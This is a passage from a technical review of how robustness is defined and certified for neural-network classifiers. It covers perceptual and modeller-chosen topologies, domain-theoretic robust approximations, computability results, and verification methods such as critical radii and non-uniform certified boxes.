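Every short interval is therefore open, so the generated topology is the ordinary one. Balls of equal radius also generate the ordinary topology. On the number line, for example, the balls of radius 0.1 around $p + 0.1$ and $q - 0.1$ intersect in exactly $(p,q)$ whenever $p < q < p + 0.2$. Applying this to each pixel separately gives the corresponding result when distance is measured by the largest pixel change, provided pixel values have no upper or lower limit.

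These intersections have a perceptual meaning. A person can't tell 10 from 10.5 by comparing them directly, but they can tell 10.5 from 9.1 and can't tell 10 from 9.1. They could therefore use a stimulus of 9.1 to tell 10 and 10.5 apart. The generated topology in effect lets them use every possible comparison of this kind.

On the bounded range from 1 to 100, the topology retains the scale only near the ends. Every neighbourhood that contains 1 also contains everything up to 1.1, so intersecting neighbourhoods cannot produce a smaller open set around 1. Between 1.1 and 90.9, the topology is again the ordinary one. The ends differ only because there are no stimuli beyond them for comparison.

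The perceptual topology therefore can't replace the relation in a definition of robustness. Kamberov points out that if a label is discontinuous at $x$ in this topology, then $x$ has an adversarial Doppelgänger. But a point can also have one where the label is continuous. For example, if the label changes at 10, it is constant on a small open interval around 9.5, but 9.5 is indiscriminable from 10.2, which has the other label. Kamberov's definition of a regular classifier avoids this problem because it uses the relation directly.

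Another option is to make the relation transitive. Studies of colour matching often do this by assuming that two lights that both match a third also match each other. For Weber's law, one could divide the positive numbers into blocks with edges at powers of 1.1 and treat intensities as alike exactly when they are in the same block. The table compares the three options on the positive numbers, using a classifier that changes its label at 12.

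| Neighbourhoods | What must share the label of 10 | Where the classifier fails | Which classifiers are robust at every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber relation | everything from 9.09 to 11 | from 10.91 to 13.2 | only constant ones |
| Generated topology | some interval around 10, however short | only at 12 | only constant ones |
| Blocks | everything from 9.85 to 10.83 | from 11.92 to 13.11 | those that change label only at block edges |

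Blocks keep a scale and allow classifiers with many labels. But 1.0999 and 1.1001 fall into different blocks, although nobody can tell them apart. A program can satisfy the block definition by rounding its input before classifying it. Wang, Gao and Qi mention a similar defence for spam filters, which replaces each word with a group of equivalent words. Rounding makes small changes inside a block harmless, but an attacker whose input is close to an edge can cross it with a tiny change.

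### Neighbourhoods that someone writes down

The scale disappears because infinitely many neighbourhoods can have arbitrarily small intersections. But if finitely many sets generate the topology, each input has a smallest neighbourhood, which is the intersection of all the generating sets that contain it, or the whole space if none does. A label is robust at an input exactly when it is constant on that smallest neighbourhood.

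Pichler and Tagliaferri get their generating sets from a modeller, a person who lists inputs that the classifier must treat reliably. She might require this for clear stop signs but accept mistakes on parking signs, or on any sign in very bad weather. They present this as a way to avoid the triviality of open neighbourhoods in Hornischer's paper, following his suggestion that similarity for humans has a different structure from pixel distance.

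Their logic can describe classifiers under any topology. Let $\|\varphi\|$ be the set of inputs where a statement $\varphi$ is true, for example the images that the classifier labels "8". Their operator $\mathcal{R}$, for "robustly", is the interior operator $\Box$ under another name. The logic also has a conditional, $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$, which means that $\varphi$ robustly implies $\psi$. It is true when

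$$\varnothing \ne \operatorname{int}\|\varphi\| \subseteq \|\psi\|.$$

For $\varphi$ to robustly imply $\psi$, there must be at least one robust case of $\varphi$, and every robust case must satisfy $\psi$. For example, "this is an 8" can robustly imply "this has two clear circles" even if the classifier also gives the label "8" to an untidy figure with one open circle, as long as that label is not robust. An engineer can therefore use the logic to state a property that all reliable answers share without claiming it for borderline ones.

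The conditional requires at least one robust case. Otherwise, a label that was robust nowhere would robustly imply everything. This requirement makes the conditional behave unusually. The formula $\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$ is false if $\varphi$ is robust nowhere, and adding a condition on the left can make a true conditional false by leaving no robust cases.

The system has the rules of classical logic, axiom 4 for $\mathcal{R}$, the usual rules for distributing $\mathcal{R}$ and $\Rightarrow$ over an implication, and the following axioms. As before, $\mathsf{E}$ means "on some input" and $\mathsf{A}$ means "on every input".

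- $(\mathcal{R}\varphi \land (\varphi \Rightarrow \psi)) \to \psi$. If $\varphi$ is robust at an input and robustly implies $\psi$, then $\psi$ is true there.
- $(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi) \to (\varphi \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}\psi)$. The robust cases of $\varphi$ form an open set inside $\|\psi\|$, so $\psi$ is robust at all of them.
- $(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi) \to \mathsf{E}\,\mathcal{R}\varphi$. A true conditional has at least one robust case.
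- $\mathsf{E}\,\mathcal{R}(\varphi \land \chi) \to ((\varphi \Rightarrow \psi) \to ((\varphi \land \chi) \Rightarrow \psi))$. One may add a condition on the left if robust cases remain.
- $\mathsf{E}(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi) \to \mathsf{A}(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi)$. A conditional is true on all inputs or on none.

Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that a formula follows from these axioms and rules exactly when it is true in every topological model. They acknowledge that the interior operator and "on every input" can together already express everything the logic can. The conditional is a convenient abbreviation. The logic also leaves out some facts about ordinary image space. That space is connected, but the axioms also hold for disconnected spaces, so they don't imply the law that is true only on connected ones.

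### Clear 3s and clear 5s

For a given classifier, let $v(p)$ be the set of inputs it labels $p$. The modeller chooses a subset $r(p)$ of $v(p)$, the inputs whose label $p$ should count as robust. The Minimal Robust Model is the smallest topology in which every $r(p)$ is open. Its open sets are the whole space and all unions of finite intersections of the chosen sets. Any other topology in which the chosen sets are open also contains these open sets, so it makes at least as many labels robust. Pichler and Tagliaferri therefore call the minimal model the strictest.

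Suppose the inputs are scanned digits and the modeller lists two sets with no image in common, $A$ for clear 3s and $B$ for clear 5s. The open sets are

$$\varnothing,\quad A,\quad B,\quad A \cup B,\quad X.$$

The smallest neighbourhood of a clear 3 is the set $A$ of all clear 3s, and that of a clear 5 is the set $B$ of all clear 5s. Every other image has only the whole space $X$ as its neighbourhood. The label of a clear 3 is therefore robust if the classifier gives that label to every clear 3. The label of a smudged figure between a 3 and a 5 is robust only if the classifier gives every image the same label.

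Continuous scores don't help a network meet this definition of robustness. If the network labels the smudged figure "3" with a small lead over "5", the label is constant in some small ball of pixel values, but that ball is not open in this topology, so the smudged figure is not robust. A neatly written 7 is not robust either, because the modeller didn't list clear 7s. This topology therefore gives no way to distinguish an unclear image from one that the modeller left out.

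These neighbourhoods allow several labels because nearness is no longer symmetric. The smudged figure's neighbourhood contains every clear 3, but a clear 3's neighbourhood doesn't contain the smudged figure. A chain that starts at a clear 3 and moves to a neighbour at each step never leaves $A$, so it can't reach a clear 5.

The edge of $A$ is still abrupt. If a clear 3 fades gradually into a clear 5, the images stop belonging to $A$ at some point, even though nobody could see the difference there. This is less serious than at the edge of a block, because the classifier may go on answering "3" for a while after the image has left $A$. But the definition doesn't require any distance between the edge of $A$ and the images that the classifier labels differently. In the one-pixel case, the modeller could list all brightnesses below 0.5 as clearly dark, and an image with brightness 0.499999 would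 then count as robustly dark. Listing only those up to 0.3 would leave a real margin, but that margin would come entirely from her choice.

### Does the topology only certify what it was given?

Each listed set $r(p)$ is open and lies inside $v(p)$, so every input in it is robustly labelled $p$, and no classifier can fail on the listed inputs. In the school bus example, the network labels the altered picture "ostrich", so the modeller can't list it as a clear school bus. She can still list the original picture on its own, and the network is then robust there. She could even list the altered picture as a clear ostrich.

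The order of the steps therefore matters. Suppose people choose 10,000 clear 3s before anyone runs the network, and the network labels 9,999 of them "3" and one "8". If $A$ stays as they chose it, no neighbourhood of a clear 3 has a constant label, so the network is robust at none of them. If the modeller follows the construction, she must remove the misclassified image from $A$, and the network is then robust at all the others. Keeping $A$ fixed gives a real test, although a harsh one, and an engineer would learn more from the percentage of clear 3s labelled correctly, 99.99 per cent, than from either verdict.

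Pichler and Tagliaferri reply that their construction gives "the least topological structure required to validate those robustness assumptions". It does prevent the modeller from adding open sets that her list doesn't require, but this limits only the robustness that the topology adds beyond the list. It doesn't provide evidence that the assumptions on her list are justified for the classifier.

Even a minimal topology can add robustness that the modeller did not require. Pichler and Tagliaferri give an example with eight digits, in which the modeller lists three images as clear 8s. The label "two clear circles" is also robust, because the classifier applies it to exactly those three images.

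A longer list of sets makes it easier for a classifier to count as robust. Suppose people fix the set of clear 3s in advance, and a network labels those with thick strokes correctly but gets some of the thin ones wrong. The network is robust at none of them. If someone adds the set of all images with thick strokes, for an unrelated purpose, the thick clear 3s get a smaller neighbourhood of their own, and the network becomes robust there without having changed. Ten overlapping sets can create up to 1,024 different smallest neighbourhoods, and with enough sets each input could be the only one in its neighbourhood.

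The modeller also can't list every clear 3 by hand. Changing one pixel of a listed image produces a different input, so a finite list would leave out most of the changes that matter. Pichler and Tagliaferri suggest marking some training images as robust examples of their class and others as ordinary ones, then training a classifier on the extra labels. The classifier should learn a large region for "8" and a smaller region inside it for "robust 8".

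This makes the requirement depend on another learned classifier, which an attacker can also try to fool. If the attacker alters a picture of something else until the classifier puts it in the core for "robust 8", the model counts the wrong answer as robust. To check the core, people would have to judge images near its edge, including images produced by an attack. Pichler and Tagliaferri describe the training procedure but report no experiment, so their paper gives no evidence of how closely a learned core would match the images people find clear.

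## Classifiers that may return several labels or none

The definitions based on perception or on a modeller's list change which inputs count as near. Another approach keeps ordinary pixel distances and changes which answers the classifier may give. Near a boundary between cats and dogs, for example, the classifier could return both labels or none.

### Answers with more than one label

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* uses domain theory, a branch of mathematics that orders pieces of information by how precise they are. The answer {cat} is more informative than {cat, dog} because it rules out a dog. Likewise, a region of inputs is more informative than a larger region that contains it. If a classifier $N$ gives each input one label, let $A_N(X)$ be the set of all labels it gives in the region $X$. Shrinking a region can remove labels but never add them,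 so $A_N$ preserves the order.

The framework's definition of robustness comes from Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017), in *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, who study machines that combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. For them, $A(C)$ is the set of states that a machine can reach from a closed set $C$ of starting states. Write $C_\delta$ for $C$ widened by $\delta$ on all sides. The map $A$ is robust if for every $C$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

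$$A(C_\delta) \subseteq A(C)_\varepsilon.$$

One example is a quantity that grows exponentially until it reaches a maximum $M$. If it starts at 0 it stays there, but from any positive start it climbs to $M$. Widening the starting set {0} by any amount therefore enlarges the reachable set from {0} to the interval from 0 to $M$, so the map from starting sets to reachable sets is not robust.

For a classifier, the framework sets the distance between any two different labels to 1. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the condition becomes $A(C_\delta) \subseteq A(C)$, so widening the region slightly must not add any labels. If the region is a single input and the classifier gives one label per input, this is open-neighbourhood robustness. When the classifier may return sets, an input on the boundary can also satisfy the condition, provided its set contains every label returned arbitrarily near it.

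The framework's own example has inputs from −1 to 1. The classifier $N$ answers $c_1$ up to and including 0, and $c_2$ above 0. It is not robust at 0, because every widening of {0} brings in $c_2$. The repair is to give each region $X$ only the labels that survive in every larger region $b$ with $X$ in its interior:

$$\hat{A}(X) = \bigcap_{X \subseteq \operatorname{int} b} A_N(b).$$

| Region | Labels $N$ gives there | Repaired answer |
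|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.2 | $c_1$ | $c_1$ |
| −0.5 to 0 | $c_1$ | $c_1, c_2$ |
| 0 alone | $c_1$ | $c_1, c_2$ |
| 0.1 alone | $c_2$ | $c_2$ |

At 0.1, the region from 0.05 to 0.15 excludes $c_1$. At 0, every larger region contains inputs on both sides, so both labels remain. The repaired map is the tightest robust approximation of $A_N$: it is robust, includes all of $N$'s labels, and adds as few labels as possible.

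Theorem 3.7 in the paper shows that if $N$ is not constant, every robust approximation returns more than one label for at least one input. An approximation must include $N$'s own label, so if it returned a single label everywhere, it would agree with $N$ everywhere. Then $N$ would be robust at every input, which is impossible because the input space is connected and $N$ is not constant.

The tightest approximation returns several labels only on the decision boundary, which usually has no volume. It also exists for every classifier, however badly trained. In the school bus example, it returns "school bus" for the original picture and "ostrich" for the altered one, unless one of them lies exactly on a boundary. Allowing sets of labels therefore removes the impossibility, but the definition based on open neighbourhoods remains trivial.

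### Robustness as continuity

On the space of images, this kind of robustness is the same as Scott continuity, the standard notion of continuity in domain theory. An order-preserving map is Scott continuous if, whenever regions shrink towards a limit, the limit receives exactly the labels that all the regions receive. In the example, the regions from $-1/n$ to $1/n$ shrink to {0} and all receive both labels. The repaired map meets the condition here because it gives both labels at 0, while $A_N$ fails because it gives only $c_1$ there.

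Moggi and colleagues also describe robustness with the robust topology, whose points are closed regions. A collection of regions is open in this topology if, for each region $C$ in it, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that the collection also contains every closed region within the $\delta$-widening of $C$. They prove that a map preserves the order and is robust exactly when it is continuous in this topology.

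Bennett and Farjudian (2026), in *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification*, studied spaces where the robust topology and the Scott topology can differ. Every Scott-open collection is open in the robust topology, and the two topologies agree on compact metric spaces, such as the cube of all images with a fixed number of pixels. Moggi and colleagues give an example of the difference on the positive numbers. The collection containing only the empty region is open in the robust topology, because the empty region stays empty however much one widens it. It is not Scott open, because the regions "$2^n$ and above" shrink to the empty region as $n$ grows, although none is empty.

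Bennett and Farjudian's remedy is to add points to the space until it is compact. They choose a base point $x_0$ and represent each point $z$ by the function

$$h_z(x) = d(x, z) - d(x_0, z),$$

then add the limits of such functions. On the number line with $x_0 = 0$, the function $h_z(x)$ equals $-x$ once $z$ is positive and larger than $x$. As $z$ grows, the functions therefore converge to $-x$, which becomes a new point at the right-hand end. The limit $x$ becomes a new point at the left-hand end.

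For spaces in which a countable set of points comes arbitrarily near every point, they define a distance on the enlarged space that is never more than twice the original one, so small widenings stay small. If the enlarged space also preserves the original topology, one can approximate a yes-or-no analysis by a Scott-continuous map on the enlarged space and carry the result back as a robust approximation. This method works for many infinite-dimensional spaces, including the standard spaces of infinite sequences. Image classifiers don't need it because their input space is already compact.

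Bennett and Farjudian also remark that every order-preserving map on a discrete space is robust. This requires a minimum distance between points, which not every discrete space has. Stored images meet the requirement, since widening a region by less than 1/255 adds no other image. But suppose a sensor's possible readings are $n$, labelled A, and $n + 1/n$, labelled B, for whole numbers $n \geq 2$. These readings form a discrete space in which the gaps shrink to zero. Any widening of the region of all A readings therefore adds some B readings, so the map from regions to labels is not robust. The proof by Moggi and colleagues rules out such cases by assuming that a ball of radius 1 contains only its centre.

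### What a program can decide

A classifier can also return no label. *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning* (Crook, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) models a classifier as a program that reads its input to ever greater precision. The program either stops and returns a label or runs for ever, which counts as "no answer". A program for the one-pixel classifier can stop once its reading shows that the brightness is below or above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it never stops, because no finite reading can rule out a slightly different brightness.

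Crook and colleagues then ask what another program can determine about such a classifier, whatever its type. They mainly consider whether the label is constant in a ball around an input.

| What happens in the ball | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every input gets the same label | constant |
| Two inputs get different labels | not constant |
| All answered inputs get the same label, but some get no answer | none, the program runs for ever |

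To find two different labels, the program runs the classifier in parallel on a list of inputs that comes arbitrarily near every point of the ball. To confirm that the label is constant, the program uses the fact that the classifier reads each input only to finite precision before labeling it, so the same label holds throughout some open set around that input. If the ball is compact, finitely many of these open sets cover it, and the program can find such a cover by searching. In the last row of the table, the program cannot stop because the classifier might still answer later.

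The result requires a space in which a program can compute distances and handle every closed ball as a compact set. Images with a fixed number of pixels meet this requirement. In spaces where only small balls are compact, the method still works for small enough radii. Crook and colleagues say their algorithms are not meant for practical use, and they do not consider running time.

They also consider computing the largest safe radius instead of choosing a radius. A program can approximate from below the largest radius within which the label is constant, and from above the distance to the nearest input with a conflicting label. They claim in Corollary 3.12 that these two numbers are equal if the input has a label, some other input has a different one, and every thin shell around the input contains an answered input.

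Even if every thin shell around an input contains answered inputs, the radius within which the label stays constant can be smaller than the distance to the nearest conflicting label. Suppose a classifier on the number line answers "normal" below 1 and "high" above 1, but gives no answer at 0.5 or at 1. Every thin shell around 0 contains answered inputs, but the label is constant around 0 only within radii below 0.5, while the nearest conflicting label is at distance 1. The two numbers agree if every unanswered input has inputs with two different labels arbitrarily near it, so that answers are missing only where labels meet.

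These results hold only if "no answer" means that the classifier returns no label, rather than an extra label such as "unknown". Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, consider a classifier that returns the label "unknown" for every input outside the known classes. No program can compute this classifier on a connected space, because the program would have to locate the exact edge of the unknown region. Crook and colleagues make a similar point about a cat picture that someone distorts step by step. If "undecided" were a definite class, there would be an exact point at which the picture stopped showing a cat.

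Boche and colleagues also ask whether a second program could flag the mistakes of a first one. They prove that if no program computes the true labels exactly, no program can decide for every input whether the first program's answer is right. They also claim that no program can recognise all the failures, which is too strong. Suppose the true label is "light" only when the brightness is above 0.5, and the first program always answers "dark". A second program can confirm every mistake by reading the brightness until the reading is precise enough to show that it exceeds 0.5. It can confirm every correct answer below 0.5 in the same way, and gives no answer only when the brightness is exactly 0.5.

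Rounding inputs to finitely many values removes these limits, because a program can then look up each value in a table. But Boche and colleagues show that no program can compute the rounding itself for every exact input. If a brightness is exactly halfway between two stored values, a program reading it can never determine which way to round it.

### Refusals that an attacker can cause

A deployed system must eventually stop and report that it is undecided, and that report is a definite output with its own boundary. The region of undecided inputs must also be wide to give any protection against an attack. One way to widen it is to return every label that the original classifier $N$ gives within distance $r$ of the input, including labels that occur at distances arbitrarily close to $r$. For the one-pixel classifier and $r = 0.1$, images with brightness from 0.4 to 0.6 then receive both labels.

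This gives a guarantee for any classifier. If an attacker moves an image $x$ to a point $x'$ at most $r$ away, then $x$ is also within $r$ of $x'$, so the set returned at $x'$ includes $N(x)$. If $N$ was right about the original image, the set still contains the right label after the attack.

However, the sets may be too large to be useful. The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. With $r = 8/255$, its sets would contain the right label for at least as many images under any attack of that size. But since such attacks reduce the network's accuracy to zero, at most about 5 per cent of unaltered images would receive a single label.

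An attacker can also push images into the undecided region. In the one-pixel case, a fifth of images receive both labels without any attack. An attacker who can change the brightness by 0.1 can push images with brightness between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.7 into that region, so two fifths of all images can end up undecided. Widening the region doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can still push in images that lie just outside the new edges.

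A change from {dark} to {dark, light} need not count as an error, because the second answer is less informative but still true if the first was. Crook and colleagues' test fits this view, since it reports a failure only when two inputs receive conflicting labels, not when a labelled input has a neighbour for which the classifier gives no answer. Leino and colleagues likewise treat "no answer" as agreeing with every label.

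The definition of a robust map does not by itself support this reply, because it allows no new labels within the chosen widening. At brightness 0.39, for example, the answer is {dark}, but any widening of 0.01 or more adds "light". The reply needs a separate rule that two answers conflict only if they share no label. Small changes can then lead from {dark} through {dark, light} to {light} without a conflict at any step.

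Whether an undecided answer is harmless depends on what the system does next. A car that receives {stop sign, speed limit sign} can slow down, which is safe in most situations but helps an attacker who wants to hold up traffic. If a malware filter lets undecided files through, an attacker only has to make a malicious file look doubtful. If the filter blocks them, this attack fails, but anyone who can slightly alter harmless files can get those blocked too. Sending undecided files to human reviewers avoids both problems only while the reviewers can keep up, and an attacker can try to overwhelm them by submitting doubtful files in bulk.

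## What it takes to test and certify robustness without a fixed ball

A fixed ball gives attackers and verifiers the same region to search, so their results bound the same number. An alternative definition needs something comparable before engineers can rely on it. The difficulty depends on how far the definition departs from the ball.

### Measuring each image's own radius

The smallest change is to keep the balls but not choose their radius in advance. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measure the critical radius of each correctly classified image, which is the largest radius within which the label provably stays the same. They measure distance by the largest change to any pixel. The share of these images with a critical radius of at least $\varepsilon$ is the robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ on those images, so the distribution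 of critical radii gives the robust accuracy at every fixed radius.

They find each radius by binary search over 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399. At each value they test, they run a complete verifier, a program that either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, given enough time and memory. If an image passes at 0.003 and fails at 0.005, they record 0.003. To save time they run two queries at once, since a pass at the larger radius makes the query at the smaller one unnecessary, and a failure at the smaller radius rules out the larger one. Each image took 11.8 queries on average, with a limit of one hour per query.

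The first experiment used 12 small MNIST networks, with 100 training and 100 test images. At a radius of 0.012, one network passed on all its training images and another on 93 per cent. At 0.04, the first passed on 49 per cent and the second on 66 per cent, so which network looks better depends on the radius.

Bosman and colleagues also report that the radii of 11 networks fit a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If so, an engineer could estimate from a small sample how many images have a dangerously small radius. But the evidence is weak for the smallest radii, which matter most, because the statistical test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves and is not very sensitive to the extremes. One network had a mean radius of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with those values puts fewer than one image in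 a million below 0.005, yet one of the 95 images had a recorded radius of 0.003, though a time-out may have cut the measurement short. When they rechecked networks with 400 other images, the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the way the test behaves on large samples, but a larger sample also makes a real mismatch easier to detect.

They also found no significant difference between training and test images, and suggest that measuring the training set is enough. However, the mean radius was lower on test images for ten of the 12 networks and equal for the other two. These are not 12 independent comparisons, because all the networks were measured on the same images. They still suggest a small difference, which samples of 100 are too small to confirm.

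An image's critical radius depends on both the image and the network. The average rank correlation between two networks' radii was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. This makes it hard to draw up a single list of "fragile images" for every network.

A larger critical radius is also not always better. Adversarial training raised one MNIST network's mean radius on training images from 0.073 to 0.290, while its test accuracy fell from 94.1 to 78.2 per cent. Jacobsen and colleagues turned about a fifth of digits into other digits with changes of at most 0.3, so some of the added radius may cover images whose true class has changed.

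### What complete verification costs

Computing the radii for the 12 MNIST networks took 8,132 hours of processor time, or about three and a half hours for each combination of image and network. Larger or more robust networks were harder to analyze. In the table, an image is "unsettled" if at least one query between its largest proven radius and its smallest known counterexample ran out of time or memory. The gap is the average distance between those two values, for images with any result.

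| Network | Training | Unsettled test images | Images with no result | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | ordinary | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, small | adversarial | 35.1% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | ordinary | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convolutional | adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 39.1% | 21.9% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | adversarial | 50.9% | 47.2% | 0.046 |
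| Traffic signs, convolutional | ordinary | 85.4% | 0% | 0.016 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

For the three adversarially trained convolutional networks, the average gap is larger than 8/255, the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10. Bosman and colleagues excluded their convolutional CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks from further analysis because they could not prove any positive radius for some images and got no result for many CIFAR-10 images.

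Complete verification takes a lot of computation even for a fixed ball, but finding a critical radius takes about 12 queries instead of one, including the hardest ones. Bosman and colleagues attribute most of the failures to radii close to the point where an image stops being robust. A fixed radius is well above or below that point for many images, and a verifier can settle those quickly. A search for the critical radius has to test radii near that point for every image.

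One could less precisely report, for each image, a certified radius that takes little compute and the size of the smallest successful attack found. These bound the critical radius from below and above, just as certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound robust accuracy. Reporting every radius this way loses no rigour, though the bounds may be far apart.

### Boxes with unequal sides

When distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, a ball is a box with equal sides, so one sensitive pixel can keep every side short. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, give each input feature $i$ its own limit $\epsilon_i$ and look for the certified box with the largest volume.

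A classifier with two inputs shows what this gains. Suppose the right label leads by 1.8, and the lead can fall by 1 for each unit of change in the first input and by 9 for each unit in the second. A box is safe as long as

$$\epsilon_1 + 9\,\epsilon_2 < 1.8.$$

With equal sides, both limits can approach 0.18. The largest product $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$ comes from limits close to 0.9 and 0.1, which give a rectangle with 2.8 times the area of the square. But the rectangle does not contain the whole square, because it excludes a change of 0.15 in the second input. If an attacker may change either input by 0.15, only the square gives a guarantee.

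For a neural network, no simple formula gives the worst lead inside a box, so Liu and colleagues bound it. Their networks can use the function $\max(0,z)$ in each hidden unit. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),$$

which traps the function between two parallel lines. Working through the layers with such bounds gives a lowest possible score $\underline{s}_c(\epsilon)$ for the right label $c$ and a highest possible score $\overline{s}_j(\epsilon)$ for every other label $j$. The task becomes

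$$\max_{\epsilon}\ \sum_i \log \epsilon_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline{s}_c(\epsilon) - \overline{s}_j(\epsilon) \ge \delta \ \text{ for all } j \ne c,$$

with a small $\delta > 0$. Maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the volume. The bounds vary smoothly enough with $\epsilon$ for gradient methods to work out which sides to lengthen. The program adds a penalty for breaking the constraint, adjusts the sides repeatedly, and finally shrinks the whole box by 1 per cent at a time until the constraint holds. Apart from rounding errors, the result is a proof.

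Liu and colleagues report the geometric mean of the limits, which is the limit for a box with equal sides and the same volume. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1.

| Data | Training | Equal limits | Unequal limits (geometric mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
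| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The volumes themselves are hard to interpret. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a ratio of 1.18 for each pixel makes the volume about $10^{57}$ times as large, although a typical limit is only 18% larger. On the SVHN networks, even the ratio is misleading. One step of an 8-bit image is 0.0078 on this scale, and the average limit of the equal-sided boxes is smaller than that, so a box of average size contains no 8-bit image except its centre. Only the adversarially trained network with unequal limits has an average limit above one step.

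Adversarially trained networks gain more because some pixels hardly affect their outputs. On a network that distinguishes 1s from 7s, the limits were small where a 7 has its horizontal stroke and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share. The boxes can therefore help show what a network relies on, even if they describe an attacker poorly.

Liu and colleagues also found that boxes around different images had nearly the same shape, with an average cosine similarity of 0.977 for an ordinary MNIST network and 0.996 for a robust one. If that held generally, one distance with a fixed weight for each pixel could replace a separate optimisation for every image, much as Erdemir and colleagues use one matrix for all inputs. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, dispute that the shapes are so similar. Cosine similarity depends mostly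 on the largest limits, while the pixels that matter to the network's output have small ones. They used the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much one pattern must be rearranged to turn it into another. For a robust convolutional MNIST network, the average distance between the patterns of two boxes was 0.057, compared with 0.045 between digits of different classes, even though the cosine similarity was 0.92. A single set of weights would therefore fit many of that network's images badly.

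Li and colleagues also let each feature move further one way than the other. In the one-pixel case with a threshold at 0.5, a symmetric interval around 0.3 can only run from 0.1 to 0.5, because the threshold on the right also limits the left. An asymmetric interval can run from 0 to 0.5. On an ordinary Fashion-MNIST network, the geometric mean of the side lengths was 1.33 times as large for asymmetric boxes as for boxes whose limits varied between features but were symmetric. The average running time rose only from 1.43 to 1.53 seconds.

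### Letting a verifier guide the growth

Methods that take seconds are fast because they use loose bounds, so a box may stop growing long before it reaches the decision boundary. *VeNuS* (2022) uses a verifier to find the directions in which a region can expand and stay robust. One version treats the verifier as a black box, so it works with any verifier. The other extends a verifier to also compute how its result would change if a side moved.

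The system's regions contained $10^{407}$ times as many distinct images as ordinary balls, and their average diameter was 1.28 times as large. The diameter is more informative, because the count multiplies small gains over all the pixels. The average diameter was also 2.49 times that of regions from another method for uneven regions. If both comparisons used the same networks, the other method's regions were narrower on average than ordinary balls.

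Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, describe a similar search in detail. Their program, MaRVeL, starts from a box containing only the input and repeats these steps:

1. The verifier finds the weakest points in the box, where the right label's lead is smallest.
2. If the lead is positive at all of them, the program saves the box and enlarges it, using the gradients at the weakest points to move away from the boundary.
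3. If a weakest point has another label, the program returns to the last safe box and freezes the sides whose growth let that point in.
4. The search ends when every side is frozen or further growth becomes too slow.

In the two-dimensional example, the input is (0.075, 0.93), and both coordinates must lie between −1 and 1. After 55 steps, the box runs from 0.075 to 0.61 horizontally and from 0.65 to 1 vertically. At step 89 the box includes a counterexample at (0.88, 0.649), so the program freezes the right-hand and lower sides. At step 90 it finds another at (0.055, 0.649) and freezes the left-hand side. The final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 horizontally and from 0.649 to 1 vertically, and its average width is within 7 per cent of the best possible.

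This box extends 0.803 to the right of the input but only 0.010 to the left, so it gives no guarantee for a change of 0.02 to the left, even if the height stays the same. The counterexample that stopped the box from extending further left lay at the bottom of the box, far below the input. A search for the largest region can thus leave the input almost at the region's edge, with little protection against small changes towards that edge.

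On the two-dimensional data, MaRVeL's boxes reached 93 per cent of the best possible average diameter, while earlier methods reached at most 26 per cent. On image and malware data, its boxes were 5.1 times as wide as theirs on average, but took 19.9 times as long to compute. The program saves time by treating only some of the network's units exactly and limiting how long the solver runs. The certificates remain valid with these shortcuts, but some sides of a box might still be able to grow.

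### Regions that depend on the network

Tighter certificates don't determine what to require of a network. A maximal box shows where a network's label is constant, and any network with continuous scores has some such box around each image it classifies correctly without a tie. Requiring robustness on a network's own maximal box is therefore no more demanding than requiring it on some open neighbourhood, so a stronger requirement has to specify how large the box must be.

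Two networks can't always be ranked by the size of their boxes. If one has limits of 0.9 and 0.1 on two inputs and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, their boxes have the same area, but each network withstands changes that the other may not. Critical radii avoid this problem because balls with the same centre are nested, so the network with the larger critical radius at an image withstands changes of every size that the other does. With unequal boxes, somebody has to decide which inputs matter more, and a box chosen on that basis before training would be a proper test.

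Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, replace the ball with a pattern of activity in the network's hidden units, because they consider neighbourhoods around known images too restrictive for verifying unseen test images. A pattern fixes some units as active or inactive, and the region consists of every input that produces the pattern. Fixing fewer units makes the region larger, which makes it harder to prove that the network gives every input in it the same label. Such a region can contain images far from any training example, but retraining the network changes it. Proving that the network gives all these inputs the same label also doesn't show that people would label them the same way.

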